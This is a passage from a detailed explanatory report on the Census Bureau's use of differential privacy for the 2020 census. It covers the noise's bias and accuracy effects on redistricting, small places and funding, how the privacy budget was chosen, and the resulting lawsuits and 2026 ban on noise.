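If the Bureau drew the noise for this block many times, it would average out to zero, and an empty group would get a negative count as often as a positive one. The Bureau also published the size of the noise, so anyone can work out how far a noisy count is likely to be from the true count.

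After post-processing, the errors no longer average out. If the Bureau replaced every negative count with zero, an empty cell whose noise has a standard deviation of 3.2 would show about 1.3 people on average, and a hundred such cells would together show about 130 people who don't exist. The original noisy counts for those cells would add up to within about 32 of zero two times out of three, because most of the errors cancel.

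TopDown's fixed sums keep these extra people from inflating the larger totals, but other counts have to fall to offset them. In a test on 2010 data, Abowd and colleagues found that blocks with homes but no residents gained 2.7 people on average, while half of all blocks with at least 1,000 residents lost 26 or more. The bias depends on the true counts, which are confidential, so the Bureau couldn't publish a formula for correcting it. The Bureau reduced the bias by fitting large totals first and details later. Abowd and colleagues call controlling these errors the hardest part of building the system.

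Post-processing also removes a lot of noise. The direct measurement of a block's population has a standard deviation of 89, yet the final block populations in the same test were off by only 4.8 people on average. The error shrinks because the blocks must add up to their block group, which the Bureau measured much more accurately. If a block group has nobody in a particular cell, every block within it must also have zero in that cell. The process that introduced the bias therefore also made block totals much more accurate and kept negative counts out of the file.

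Larger budgets bring diminishing returns. When the Bureau raised the ρ for persons by 10% in another test, average errors fell by only about 3%.

### The noisy measurement files

The noisy measurement files contain the counts after the Bureau added noise but before it adjusted them. They cover all eleven tables for each area, and include negative numbers and totals that don't equal the sum of their parts. They are harder to use than the published tables, but their noise has a known size and no bias.

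Statisticians need this to attach a margin of error to a result. For example, a county's noisy population will be within about four people of the Bureau's confidential count 95% of the time. The published tables come with no such formula. Ford and Danahy cite the view that most statistically trained users could have worked with the noisy counts, and that post-processing was mainly a response to political expectations of what census data should look like. Some researchers later sued for the noisy counts.

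Releasing the noisy counts would not have used up any more of the budget, because ε and ρ already describe them. But the margin for a single block's total would be about 175 people either way, so users would have to combine many measurements from different levels to get a useful estimate. Abowd and colleagues describe early attempts to do this as promising but limited by the computing power they require.

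### What an ε near 20 guarantees

An ε of 19.61 guarantees very little on its own, because it allows a result to be up to about 330 million times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another.

Results anywhere near this limit would be extremely rare. If we treat the noise as ordinary Gaussian noise, then even in the worst case the logarithm of this factor follows a bell curve with a mean of 2.63 (the value of ρ) and a standard deviation of 2.29. A typical factor is therefore about 14. The more accurate ε of 17.44 corresponds to a result more than six standard deviations above the mean.

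Terada and colleagues express the difference as a test. An attacker sees all the noisy counts and knows every record in the country except one, which they have narrowed down to two possibilities, A and B. The test measures how often the attacker can correctly answer B when the truth is B, if they are allowed to wrongly answer B in, say, 1% of the cases where the truth is A.

| Wrong answers allowed | Limit implied by ε = 17.44 | Limit implied by ρ = 2.63 | Estimate for Gaussian noise |
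|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | nearly 100% | 70% | 49% |
| 5% | nearly 100% | 95% | 74% |
| 10% | nearly 100% | 96% | 84% |

The limits from ρ match those from a plain ε between 2.9 and 4.3. The census still doesn't satisfy the original definition with such an ε, because Gaussian noise never does. The estimates in the last column rest on an approximation, but Terada and colleagues report that they agree closely with a simulation by Bureau researchers in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022).

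So critics who judged the census by its ε of 19.61 underestimated the protection. It was still far from complete, because this attacker could detect B about half the time, compared with 1% for someone guessing without the data. Real attackers know much less, and when the Bureau simulated an attack on the 2020 method, the attacker's accuracy was close to that of guessing.

None of these figures covers the invariants. The National Academies panel found it unclear how much they weaken the guarantee, and *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the method's effects on redistricting, calls its overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood". Bureau staff compared the final 2020 file with the confidential data to look for unacceptable errors, a check that the formal accounts don't cover. The redistricting file was only the first release, and later files added to the same people's privacy loss.

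*A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (Su, Su and Wang, 2026) calculates the exact privacy loss for one of those later files, which adds details such as age and household type, instead of relying on the upper limit that ρ provides. It finds that the Bureau could have given the same guarantee with 15% to 25% less noise variance, reducing the typical error in the noisy counts by 8% to 13%.

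## How much accuracy did data users lose?

The noise in the final 2020 data barely changed the populations of counties and congressional districts. It did more damage to counts for blocks, villages and small ethnic groups, and to tables that link people to their households. Some of the best-known warnings came from studies of trial files that had much more noise than the final release.

Nobody outside the Census Bureau can compare the published 2020 counts with the confidential ones. Most researchers compared the trial files, which used 2010 data, with the official 2010 tables. This comparison gives the exact error for total population, because swapping left the number of people in every block unchanged, but not for race, because the official race counts also contain errors from swapping.

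### Equal districts

People who draw electoral maps usually build districts from voting precincts of about 1,200 people, and they need to know each district's total population. Courts require congressional districts to be as equal in population as practicable, and many states balance theirs to within one person. For state legislative districts, courts normally accept a gap of up to 10% between the largest and smallest.

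Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, tested two trial files from April 2021, one with an ε of 4.5 and a less noisy one with an ε of 12.2. Even in the less noisy file, the average precinct was off by 18 people, or about 1%. From that file they generated 10,000 congressional maps of Pennsylvania in which no district differed from the average by more than 0.1%, or roughly 700 people. By the official 2010 counts, 9,915 of those maps exceeded that limit. The researchers concluded that the noise made it "impossible" to follow the rule of one person, one vote as courts then interpreted it.

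The Bureau then raised the total ε to 19.61 and changed its post-processing. Kenny and colleagues reran their tests with these final settings and reported the results in a postscript that is less alarming than the paper's abstract. In the states they studied, errors in congressional district populations had ranged from −2,153 to +2,164 people, and now ranged from −216 to +319. An error of 319 people is less than 0.05% of a district's population, but it still means nobody can balance districts to the last person. *Census TopDown* points out that the census was never accurate enough to justify that practice.

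State legislative districts are smaller, so the same error is a larger share of each district's population. Cianfarani and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, used the final settings to generate maps for 93 of the 99 state legislative chambers. They allowed each district to differ from the average by up to 5%, roughly equivalent to the courts' 10%. In half the chambers, at least 40% of the maps that met this limit in the noisy data broke it in the official data.

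The breaches were mostly small. In more than half of the chambers, no map drawn to a stricter limit of 4.5% exceeded 5%. With a limit of 4%, the same was true in 90% of chambers. So map-drawers can allow for the noise by using a slightly stricter limit. The test omits six chambers, including the lower houses of New Hampshire and Vermont, because the program could not find balanced maps there using whole precincts. These chambers have some of the smallest districts, where noise is likely to matter most.

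When Cianfarani and Cohen wrote, no court had decided whether the law requires map-drawers to leave that slack. In its lawsuit, Alabama treated the confidential counts as the standard that districts must meet, and Kenny and colleagues read the law the same way. Cianfarani and Cohen think that only the published counts should matter, partly because nobody can enforce a rule that depends on confidential figures. Their reading seems more workable, and under it the noise makes districts slightly less equal but doesn't make any map illegal.

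### Voting-rights cases

Lawyers who challenge a map under the Voting Rights Act usually have to show that they could draw an additional district in which a minority makes up more than half of the voting-age population. They also have to show that racial groups vote differently. For both, they need counts by race for precincts or blocks.

One case that Kenny and colleagues revisited was about the school board of East Ramapo, New York. An expert witness had estimated each voter's race from their name and the racial mix of their block. Kenny and colleagues repeated this with the trial file at an ε of 12.2 and generated 10,000 plans for the board. According to the official data, 6,774 of the plans had two districts with a Black and Hispanic majority. The noisy data showed fewer than two such districts in 58% of those plans, and it did not show more such districts than the official data in any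 of the 10,000.

With the final settings, Cianfarani and Cohen found errors in the opposite direction. In 9% of randomly generated maps for Georgia's state house, the noisy and official data gave different numbers of majority-Black districts, and the official data nearly always showed fewer. That share rose to 66% when they searched for maps with as many majority-Black districts as possible, as lawyers do in these cases. This is to be expected, because such a search produces many districts just over 50% and favours those in which the noise happened to raise the Black share. Some of the discrepancies may also come from swapping.

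Experts often show that groups vote differently by plotting, for example, each precinct's Hispanic share against its vote for a candidate and fitting a line. A steeper line means more polarised voting. *Census TopDown* reports a test of this method on reconstructed 2010 records for Texas. The levels below the nation shared an ε of between 0.25 and 2, so the data were far noisier than the final release. In Dallas County, the noise flattened the lines and made voting look less polarised than it was. But most of the flattening came from tiny precincts, where a few extra people change the percentages a lot. It almost disappeared when the researchers dropped those precincts or gave more weight to precincts with more votes. Since the method still worked on much noisier data, it should also work on the final data, at least in places like Dallas.

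### Villages, reservations and small groups

Some villages and American Indian reservations have fewer than 100 residents. Above all, they need an accurate total from the census. At the final settings, Cianfarani and Cohen put the typical error at about 25% of the population for urban blocks, but only 0.31% for counties with fewer than 1,000 people.

Tiny counties lose little accuracy because the Bureau measured every county directly. But according to the National Academies panel, about 40% of incorporated places cross tract boundaries, and almost 40% of reservations cross county boundaries. The Bureau seems not to have fully understood the problem until December 2019, when users showed that errors were much larger for areas that cross these boundaries. It then adjusted its geographic hierarchy to better fit towns and tribal areas, but users still found anomalies in later trial files.

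Data users also lost detail on small ethnic and tribal groups. In 2010, the Bureau's most detailed file included a group only if it had at least 100 people in an area, but provided up to 61 tables on that group for a single census tract. The 2020 version covers groups with as few as 22 people, but gives only their total population and a breakdown by sex and age. A companion file covers household type and home ownership. The 2020 version includes cities but not towns, although towns run local government in many states.

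### Ages, households and health

Demographers and health researchers need counts by age, sex and race, often as denominators for rates. If a village has 20 residents over 80 but the published table shows 16, its death rate for that age group will look 25% too high.

The panel cites work by Vink, who represents New York in a federal-state programme on population estimates. Vink graded the trial files by whether their average error stayed below 10%. The August 2022 file was much better than the October 2019 file, but age data for small places were still a problem.

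Tables about households were less accurate even in larger areas. Because the Bureau added noise to counts of people and housing units separately, dividing one by the other could give an average household of less than one person. The Bureau warned users not to do this calculation with the redistricting file. It also cut the number of block-level tables in its main file on age and housing from 73 to 36. It decided to publish the more complex tables linking people to households only for states and the nation, so a county can't use them to find out how many of its children live in a certain type of household.

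Users also lost a way to judge the quality of the count. The Bureau published figures on how it had obtained answers in each tract, but added noise with an ε of 3 to protect privacy. For households that hadn't responded on their own, the shares counted through a household member, a neighbour or similar informant, and government records should have added up to roughly 100%. In many tracts the published shares added up to a total far from 100%. The panel could not think of a plausible attack that this noise would have prevented.

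### School funding

Many funding formulas use population or poverty figures, so critics feared that noise would send money to the wrong places. The main study, Ryan Steed's *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, examines Title I, the federal programme for school districts with many children from low-income families. Steed led the project at Carnegie Mellon University, and Nextgov described it in *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022).

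Nobody knows the true number of poor children in each district. Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023) explain in *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* that they simulated ordinary data error by drawing alternative figures from a bell curve around the official estimates. They then calculated how much money each district would have lost or gained, and did the same for a possible differentially private method. The privacy noise misdirected some money, but ordinary data error misdirected far more and particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups.

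In *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*, Cui, Gong and colleagues objected to how Steed and colleagues' study estimated losses from data error, and Steed and colleagues accepted their alternative as a valuable improvement. A bigger limitation for the census dispute is that the study tested a hypothetical privacy method on poverty estimates, so although its results make large funding errors from the 2020 noise seem unlikely, it didn't measure those errors.

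### Noise beside ordinary census errors

Every census misses some people and counts others twice or in the wrong place. *Evaluating Bias and Noise* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) compares the Bureau's estimates of these errors with the effect of the 2020 method at its final settings. The figures below are average errors in a block's total population. The median inhabited block has 23 people.

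| Source of error | Average error per block |
|---|---|
| People missed or wrongly included | 5.5 |
| Other errors, such as wrong locations | 1.5 |
| 2020 method, after post-processing | 4.9 |
| 2020 noisy counts, before post-processing | 39.1 |
| Swapping | 0 |

The noise adds to the census's other errors. Kenny and colleagues estimate that it raised the error variance of block populations by about 75%, which makes the typical error about a third larger. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the Bureau estimates the error from people missed or wrongly included at only 0.4, so the noise is by far the larger source of error there.

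In counties, the noise caused less error than miscounting did. *Intervenor-Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief from the side defending the census methods in a Florida lawsuit, puts the average county error from noise at 1.86 people. The figure comes from Cory McCartan, who had co-written the critical 2021 study. Cianfarani and Cohen cite estimates that the 2020 census undercounted Black residents by 3.30% and Hispanic residents by 4.99%, and overcounted white residents by 0.66%. At the national rate, the census would have missed about 500 people in a county with 10,000 Hispanic residents. According to the same brief, the Bureau also added 169,000 people nationwide by estimating the populations of some dormitories, nursing homes and similar places that it could not count during the pandemic.

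Post-processing makes some of the errors from noise systematic, and these are harder for data users to handle than purely random errors. Kenny and colleagues compared two separate runs of the 2020 method on the same 2010 data. For towns and other places, the correlation between the errors in the two runs was as high as 0.63, so about 40% of the variation would recur each time the Bureau redrew the noise. Racially mixed precincts, for example, lost one to three people on average. They had found the same pattern in 2021, and reported in their postscript that the final settings roughly halved it.

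### The errors that swapping hid

Swapping kept block populations exact but changed who was recorded as living there. The Bureau never published any measure of the resulting error for 1990, 2000 or 2010, so users tended to treat the official tables as true.

Kenny and colleagues found a way to estimate these errors without seeing the confidential data. In April 2023, the Bureau released a noisy measurement file for 2010. The gap between a swapped count and a noisy count is the swapping error minus the noise. The two are independent, so over many areas

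average (swapped count − noisy count)² ≈ average (swapping error)² + variance of the noise.

If the average squared gap is 110 and the noise has a variance of 100, the average squared swapping error is about 10, or a typical error of about three people. The true count cancels out of the gap. The estimates are rough because each is the difference between two large numbers, and 3 of the 40 in the main comparison were negative.

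Researchers found little difference in accuracy between swapping and the 2020 method. For counts by race, the typical error in a block was about three people under both. For the smallest groups, the error could exceed the size of the group. Users who had compared the trial files with the official 2010 tables had therefore blamed the new noise for some errors that swapping had caused.

*Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) reconstructs a version of swapping from Bureau publications, court documents and interviews with staff. It also finds that the two methods can produce errors of similar size, but that these errors can push a statistic in different directions. An apparent trend from one census to the next could therefore be partly due to the change in method.

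### Correcting for known noise

The Bureau published the size of its noise, so users can in principle account for it, which they could never do with swapping. *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users* (McCartan, Simko and Imai, 2023) explains how to do this with the noisy measurement files.

The same statistic appears in these files several times. A county's Hispanic population, for example, has its own noisy count, and users can also add it up from the table of Hispanic origin by voting age. Suppose that the direct count is 2,006 with a variance of 10, and the sum from the other table is 2,016 with a variance of 40. The best combination weights each figure by one over its variance, so the direct count gets four times the weight:

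(4 × 2,006 + 1 × 2,016) / 5 = 2,008

The combined figure has a variance of 8, lower than that of either part, and a 95% margin of error of about six people. For an area outside the Bureau's hierarchy, such as a school district, users should add up the whole tracts inside it, then the whole block groups in what remains, then single blocks for the rest. This keeps down the number of noisy counts they add together.

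Analysts can also correct regression slopes that noise has flattened. If the true values of the variable on the horizontal axis have a variance of 300 and the noise adds 100, the fitted slope will be about 300/400, or 75%, of the real one. An analyst who knows the noise variance can divide the fitted slope by 0.75 to estimate the real slope. This simple correction doesn't work on post-processed tables.

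Few people do any of this. The Bureau released the 2020 noisy measurement file in June 2023, almost two years after the redistricting data, and McCartan and colleagues describe four obstacles to using it:

- The documentation ran to about eight pages, and the meaning of the codes was in uncommented program files elsewhere.
- The data came in a nested format that ordinary statistical software can't analyse directly.
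- Users had to work out for themselves which noisy counts to combine for each familiar statistic.
- The areas didn't match the usual block groups, tracts and counties, and some were missing because the Bureau had merged them with larger ones.

Better files would not solve everything. *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (2023) argues that most analysts lack the training or computing power to make the corrections. Anyone who used the noisy counts in place of the published ones without correcting them would usually get worse answers, as the 39.1 in the table above suggests. Abowd (2023), in *Noisy Measurements Are Important*, replied to McCartan and colleagues that the Bureau should redesign the published tables instead. With better-chosen tables, it could take fewer noisy measurements, avoid the bias from post-processing, and print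 a margin of error beside every number.

### Which complaints the final data bear out

The National Academies panel concluded in 2023 that the new method had left some variables and types of area "of questionable utility" and others missing. It did not reject differential privacy itself, and it found virtually no difference between the 2020 and 2010 redistricting files in how well they met map-drawers' needs. That finding and the tests at the final settings largely refute the claim that states could no longer draw fair districts. The concern about majority-minority districts is better founded, since a small error can move a district across the 50% line.

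The complaints from small governments and demographers are the best supported. Implausible block counts remained in the official 2020 release, and at least two private companies now sell versions with those counts smoothed or otherwise altered. The panel also agreed that users lacked practical guidance and anything like a confidence interval. The Bureau's main advice had been to combine blocks into larger areas, which doesn't help a village of only a few blocks.

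For 2030, the panel recommended publishing unaltered population totals for every government, however small, including tribal areas and school districts. The panel thought the Bureau had not shown why it couldn't do this while still protecting the rest of the data reasonably well.

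## Who set the census privacy budget, and what say did data users have?

A committee of senior Census Bureau officials set the privacy budget for the 2020 census. Data users could comment on trial files, and their complaints helped raise the total ε for the redistricting file from 6 to 19.61. But users had no vote, and the committee had ordered a new method before the Bureau asked the wider public which tables people needed.

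### The committee and the department above it

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee dates from 2001 and decides the Bureau's policy on privacy and confidentiality. Eleby's *Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee* (2021) lists fourteen members, all Bureau officials. Ron Jarmin, the deputy director, chaired it. John Abowd, whose directorate had developed the new method, sat on it alongside the heads of the census, the demographic programmes and field operations. Nobody on the committee represented data users, state governments or privacy groups. A Census Bureau newsletter, *New DAS Phase*, described the members as "senior career executives", meaning civil servants and not political appointees.

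The committee chose from a range of options prepared by technical staff, who ran the experiments and illustrated how accurate the tables would be at different values of ε. Eleby's list of the committee's decisions shows that it settled the main question early. In January 2010, before that year's census began, the committee acknowledged that its protections would probably not be good enough for 2020. In February 2018 it suspended the planned 2020 tables and ordered a new system. The public notice asking people which census tables they used came out five months later.

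Federal law gives authority over the census to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Bureau. In September 2020, Jarmin wrote to two colleagues that the department's political appointees were getting involved in technical matters to an "unprecedented" degree. According to Michigan Public (2022), the appointees had pressed civil servants to change their plans for protecting privacy. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, examined records that included disclosure avoidance among the topics officials planned to raise with Wilbur Ross, then the Secretary.

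The committee nevertheless made the final choice in June 2021, under a new administration, when Jarmin was also the Bureau's acting director. In June 2026 the department used its authority to issue a directive banning noise. *Differential Privacy Changes*, by the Connecticut data organisation CTData, described the directive as issued "quietly".

### How the trial files worked

The Bureau first used the new method on data from a 2018 rehearsal in Rhode Island, with an ε of 0.25. It warned users that the results were only a test of its software. In the first half of 2019, users asked for a trial on data they knew, and participants in a National Academies workshop that June supported the request.

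Starting in October 2019, the Bureau ran the confidential 2010 answers through the new method and published the results. A town planner could then see how much a town's numbers differed between the official 2010 tables and the trial file.

In the Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), officials warned that nobody outside the Bureau could make a "true" comparison, because swapping had altered the official tables by an amount the Bureau kept secret. They also wrote that the trial budget was not a forecast of the final one, because the method would improve and later tables would also need a share of the budget.

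The Bureau then kept the budget for data about people at the same level through four releases. This was a sensible way to test software, because if the budget stays the same and the errors shrink, the improvement must come from the algorithm. But most users wanted to know whether the 2020 data would be good enough for their work, and for eighteen months they could only examine files with far more noise than the Bureau intended to use. Officials explained in the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) that they had tuned those files for privacy and not for accurate redistricting data.

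### From 6 to 19.61

| Trial file | ε, persons | ε, housing | Total | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 4 | 2 | 6 | First national trial |
| May 2020 | 4 | sources differ | – | Better post-processing |
| September 2020, corrected in November | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Separate hierarchy for tribal areas |
| April 2021, old budget | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | For comparison with earlier files |
| April 2021, new budget | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | Accuracy target for race and ethnicity |
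| June 2021, final settings | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | More budget for block groups and larger areas |

For May 2020, the National Academies panel gives a housing budget of 2 but notes that the Bureau ran out of time to issue the housing tables. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, gives a total budget of 4.5 in *Consistency and Privacy for the 2020 Census* (2022). The Bureau later wrote that all the files before April 2021 had a housing budget of 0.5, which contradicts its memorandum on the first file.

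The Bureau arrived at the higher budget of April 2021 through more than 600 experimental runs. Its target was for the share of the largest racial or ethnic group, in areas with more than 500 people, to be within five percentage points of the confidential figure 95% of the time. It announced the new budget in a court filing on 13 April and released the files at the end of the month.

In *Developing the DAS*, the Census Bureau asked users whether the data were satisfactory for their purposes, how much more accuracy they would need, and whether they saw any confidentiality problems. Users had until 28 May to reply, which gave them about four weeks with the first trial file whose budget was anywhere near the final one. The committee made its decision on 8 June, so it had eleven days to consider the last comments. The National Academies panel found that many users lacked the staff to respond in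 such short periods, and that others did not know they could comment.

The budget kept growing after the redistricting file. For that file and the next one combined, ε rose from about 40 in the March 2022 trial to 53 in the final May 2023 version. The panel notes that the Bureau never set an overall limit for all its 2020 tables, although in theory it should have fixed a total first and then divided it. In practice the "budget" was a running total that the committee could increase whenever a new file needed more accuracy.

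### Whose complaints led to changes

Tribal governments had considerable influence on the design. The large errors for reservations became known at a National Academies workshop in December 2019. The National Congress of American Indians sent the Bureau recommendations on tribal data and on consulting data users. The Bureau replied on 1 July 2020 in a letter published by the Brennan Center (2022). Members of the Congressional Native American Caucus also asked for accurate tribal data and a later deadline for the decision.

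That September, the Bureau gave tribal areas their own hierarchy within each state. Accuracy for these areas fell again in the April 2021 file. After users reported the drop, the Bureau changed the hierarchy once more.

In a 2020 letter to Tim Storey, then head of the National Conference of State Legislatures, the Bureau also ranked redistricting and enforcement of the Voting Rights Act among the most important uses of its data (Brennan Center, 2022). It based its accuracy target for race and ethnicity on these priorities.

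In June 2021, the Census Bureau (2021) published a list of complaints about the April file and its response to each:

- Users had found that errors differed systematically between large and small areas, and between mixed and uniform ones. The Bureau adjusted the post-processing.
- They wanted better counts for towns and tracts. The Bureau changed the hierarchy and gave these counts more of the budget.
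- They wanted better race and ethnicity data, and better figures on how many homes were occupied. The Bureau raised the budget for both.

The Bureau refused requests for nearly perfect block-level accuracy because it thought granting them would leave no effective privacy protection. It also rejected a proposal from state demographers for exact counts of occupied homes, with at least one resident in each. This would have removed some of the strangest results, such as blocks with residents but no occupied housing, but it would also have added constraints to a system that already had trouble meeting the existing ones.

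The Bureau did not always follow the advice of even its official advisers. In May 2021, its Scientific Advisory Committee asked it not to add noise to local figures on the quality of the count, or to explain how anyone could use such figures in an attack. JASON advised spending none of the privacy budget on them. Eleby's slides from that November show that the policy committee expected users to document a need before it would release such figures. The Bureau still added noise to them, and gave no explanation that the National Academies panel found convincing.

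### Privacy and accuracy as public goods

Economists have a theory of how an agency should choose a privacy budget. The court filing *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021) cites *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, a 2019 article by Abowd and the economist Ian Schmutte.

Abowd and Schmutte treat both privacy and accuracy as public goods. Everyone who reads a published table gets the same accuracy, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. The limit on privacy loss, ε, also applies to everyone in the data. A resident who cares a lot about privacy can't get a smaller ε for her own record, and a city can't get a more accurate table without everyone else getting it too.

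The agency should therefore add up what each extra bit of accuracy is worth to everybody, and compare that with what the extra privacy loss costs everybody. It should keep raising the budget until the two are equal:

(total value of one more unit of accuracy) × (accuracy gained per unit of budget) = (total cost of one more unit of privacy loss)

The second factor is the technical rate of exchange, which the mathematics of differential privacy supplies. The other two depend on what people want.

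A toy version shows how much hangs on them. With the Bureau's noise, the variance of a count is 1/ρ. Suppose that each unit of variance costs society an amount a, and each unit of ρ costs it an amount b in lost privacy. The total cost is

a/ρ + bρ,

which is lowest when ρ = √(a/b). The persons budget was a ρ of about 1.06 in the less noisy April 2021 file and 2.56 in the final settings. For the first figure to be right, a/b would have to be about 1.1. For the second, it would have to be about 6.6, nearly six times as high. People's preferences can't have changed that much in six weeks. The committee must have revised its idea of what accuracy was worth, after a month of hearing from people who wanted more of it.

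It had no good way to check that idea. Neither accuracy nor privacy has a market price, and users who don't pay for accuracy have no reason to limit what they ask for. When the Bureau asked in 2018 which tables people needed, many said they needed all of them. The evidence about respondents was no more useful. In a survey Abowd cites, 28% of people were extremely or very concerned about the confidentiality of their census answers, and another 25% were somewhat concerned, but those figures don't show how much error in their town's population count they would accept in return for stronger protection. Abowd and Schmutte wrote that further progress would require better estimates of what people would pay for accuracy and for privacy.

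Adding up the benefits is also a problem, because a village of 80 people will nearly always count for less than a city. The National Academies panel reports that a rural demographer named Mueller objected at a 2022 workshop that "small groups and places have just as much of a right to accuracy". On this view, the Bureau owes accuracy to each community, whatever the total benefit.

Other users disputed which statistics needed privacy protection. Nagle and Kuhn, who studied a Tennessee law that distributes sales tax by population, argued in 2019 that nobody had ever considered the number of people in a town private. If so, publishing that number exactly would cause no loss of privacy in the toy model. The Bureau answered that every exact count makes the others harder to protect.

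### Dividing the budget

Users also competed for shares of the budget. Tracts had 17% of the persons budget in the final settings, so halving the noise in their tables would have required quadrupling that share to 68%. This would have left 32% instead of 83% for everything else, from states down to blocks.

JASON found that the Bureau split the budget evenly among geographic levels and tables in its early trials, and later shifted it towards the needs of redistricting. Tables of race by Hispanic origin for tracts and block groups received large shares because voting-rights cases depend on them. This shift worked against people who wanted accurate data for single blocks.

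Users could avoid this competition by asking for a larger total budget. A higher ε made almost everyone's tables more accurate but weakened privacy protection for respondents, who had few people arguing for them. Many privacy advocates stayed out of the debate, partly because they knew that minority communities needed good data. Specialists in differential privacy had asked for the noisy counts from before post-processing so they could judge the system themselves. They didn't get the counts in time, and many declined to endorse the system.

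Users who did want to weigh the privacy side had little information about it. They could measure the error in their own town's data, but the National Academies panel found that the Bureau never gave them an understandable measure of how much risk a higher ε added. The published values of ε did not provide one. JASON calculated an upper limit on how often an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate could tell two versions of a record apart. That limit is 90% at an ε of 4.5 and already 99.8% at 6, so the formal guarantee was almost the same for the first trial file and the final settings. Terada and colleagues published tighter limits five years later.

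So the consultation could tell the committee a lot about errors and very little about privacy. It is no surprise that ε went up.

### Why consultation did not bring agreement

Raising the budget more than threefold did not satisfy the critics. One reason is that many users, as JASON observed, treat a published figure as "the one true number". They knew that the census missed people, but often had no idea that the Bureau had been deliberately altering its data since 1990. The Bureau's scientists expected users to welcome a method whose noise they could finally measure, but users instead learned that the Bureau would add errors to the new data and had also put errors into the old data, which it had encouraged them to trust.

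The trial files made this worse. When a user reported a gap between a trial file and the official 2010 table, the Bureau would reply that the official table was also wrong, but could not say by how much. Users had to take the Bureau's word because only it could check the confidential file.

The Bureau asked how much noise was acceptable for each use, but some of its most prominent critics, including Ruggles and Van Riper, did not accept that the threat justified the change. No value of ε could settle that disagreement. The committee had closed the question of whether to make the change in February 2018, and comments on a trial file were a poor way to reopen it.

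The Bureau published its code and settings, which it had never done for swapping. This helped computer scientists, but most users couldn't tell from the code what would happen to their county, and reading it gave them no say in the decision. According to the National Academies panel, the Bureau decided on most cuts to its tables by itself. In May 2023, for instance, it dropped its planned local tables on people and their households without first discussing it with users.

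The Bureau's defence starts with its legal duty to protect respondents, whether or not data users agree. Abowd adds that the census depends in practice on voluntary cooperation, and that people would stop answering if the Bureau exposed their data. This is plausible for a publicised breach, but it doesn't establish whether setting ε at 20 instead of 12 would change anyone's willingness to answer.

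The Bureau can also point out that users had more say in 2020 than ever before. In 2010, it chose the swapping rate in secret, without consulting anyone. JASON praised the openness of the new process and considered the rising budget a natural result of listening to complaints. Abowd and a colleague, Michael Hawes, later acknowledged underestimating how hard it would be to communicate with users.

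The National Academies panel put most of the blame on timing. The Bureau usually tests major changes to the census for years, often across several censuses, but it adopted this one late, without a trial in census conditions or a fallback. The delay also ruled out a possible compromise. The panel thought that using fewer than 63 racial categories in the redistricting file could have given much stronger privacy without making the file less useful for drawing districts. State legislatures, redistricting commissions, the political parties and their consultants would have had to agree to that, and by 2018 there was no time left to get their agreement.

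## What did the lawsuits and the 2026 ban on noise change?

No court has ruled on how much noise the Census Bureau may add to its tables. Alabama sued in 2021, before there were final data to judge. A records lawsuit ended once the Bureau agreed to release the noisy counts, and a Florida case filed in 2025 came too late. In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned noise. The law on confidentiality did not change, so the Bureau now has to protect people by publishing less detail.

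### Alabama's attempt to stop the noise

Alabama sued the Commerce Department and the Bureau in March 2021 to block differential privacy, according to the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). It asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the Bureau from using the method while the case continued. In late June the court refused the injunction and dismissed many of the state's claims, according to EPIC's *Federal Court Rejects Challenge to Census Privacy Protections* (2021). EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, had filed a brief that called differential privacy "the only credible technique" against re-identification. The Bureau's own tests don't support a claim that strong, because they covered only some forms of swapping and suppression.

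Alabama sued too early for a court to judge the noise by its effects. The Bureau's policy committee had chosen the final privacy budget only about three weeks before the ruling, and the redistricting file did not come out until 12 August. Alabama said it would not appeal, but EPIC thought the case might develop further once the data were public. The state eventually dropped the case, according to Michigan Public, and map-drawers across the country used the noisy data.

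### A lawsuit over the noisy counts

*Phillips v. Census Bureau* was about access to the 2020 noisy measurement files, which hold the counts after the Bureau added noise and before it adjusted them. Phillips, a professor at Columbia University, wanted to find out how much distortion the adjustments had caused. He requested the files under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records and lets people sue when an agency misses its deadline. The Bureau missed the deadline, and Phillips sued on 31 October 2022 with help from Harvard Law School's Election Law Clinic, according to a case summary by the American Redistricting Project.

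In January 2023, the Bureau announced it would recreate and release the noisy file for the 2010 data. On 27 March it promised the 2020 file as well, and Phillips dropped the suit two weeks later. No judge decided whether the law required the release. Specialists were already asking for these counts before the suit, so the Bureau might have released them anyway, but the timing suggests the suit helped. Outsiders could then examine the noise separately from the adjustments. The 2010 file also let Kenny and colleagues estimate the errors from swapping.

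### The Florida case

*University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* began in September 2025. The plaintiffs are two Republican groups in Florida, some of their officers, and Byron Donalds, a Florida congressman. America First Legal, a group that the White House aide Stephen Miller helped found, brought the case to obtain new 2020 census results, according to Michigan Public. The plaintiffs challenged differential privacy and one form of imputation, which used estimates to fill gaps in the count of people living in dormitories, nursing homes and similar places.

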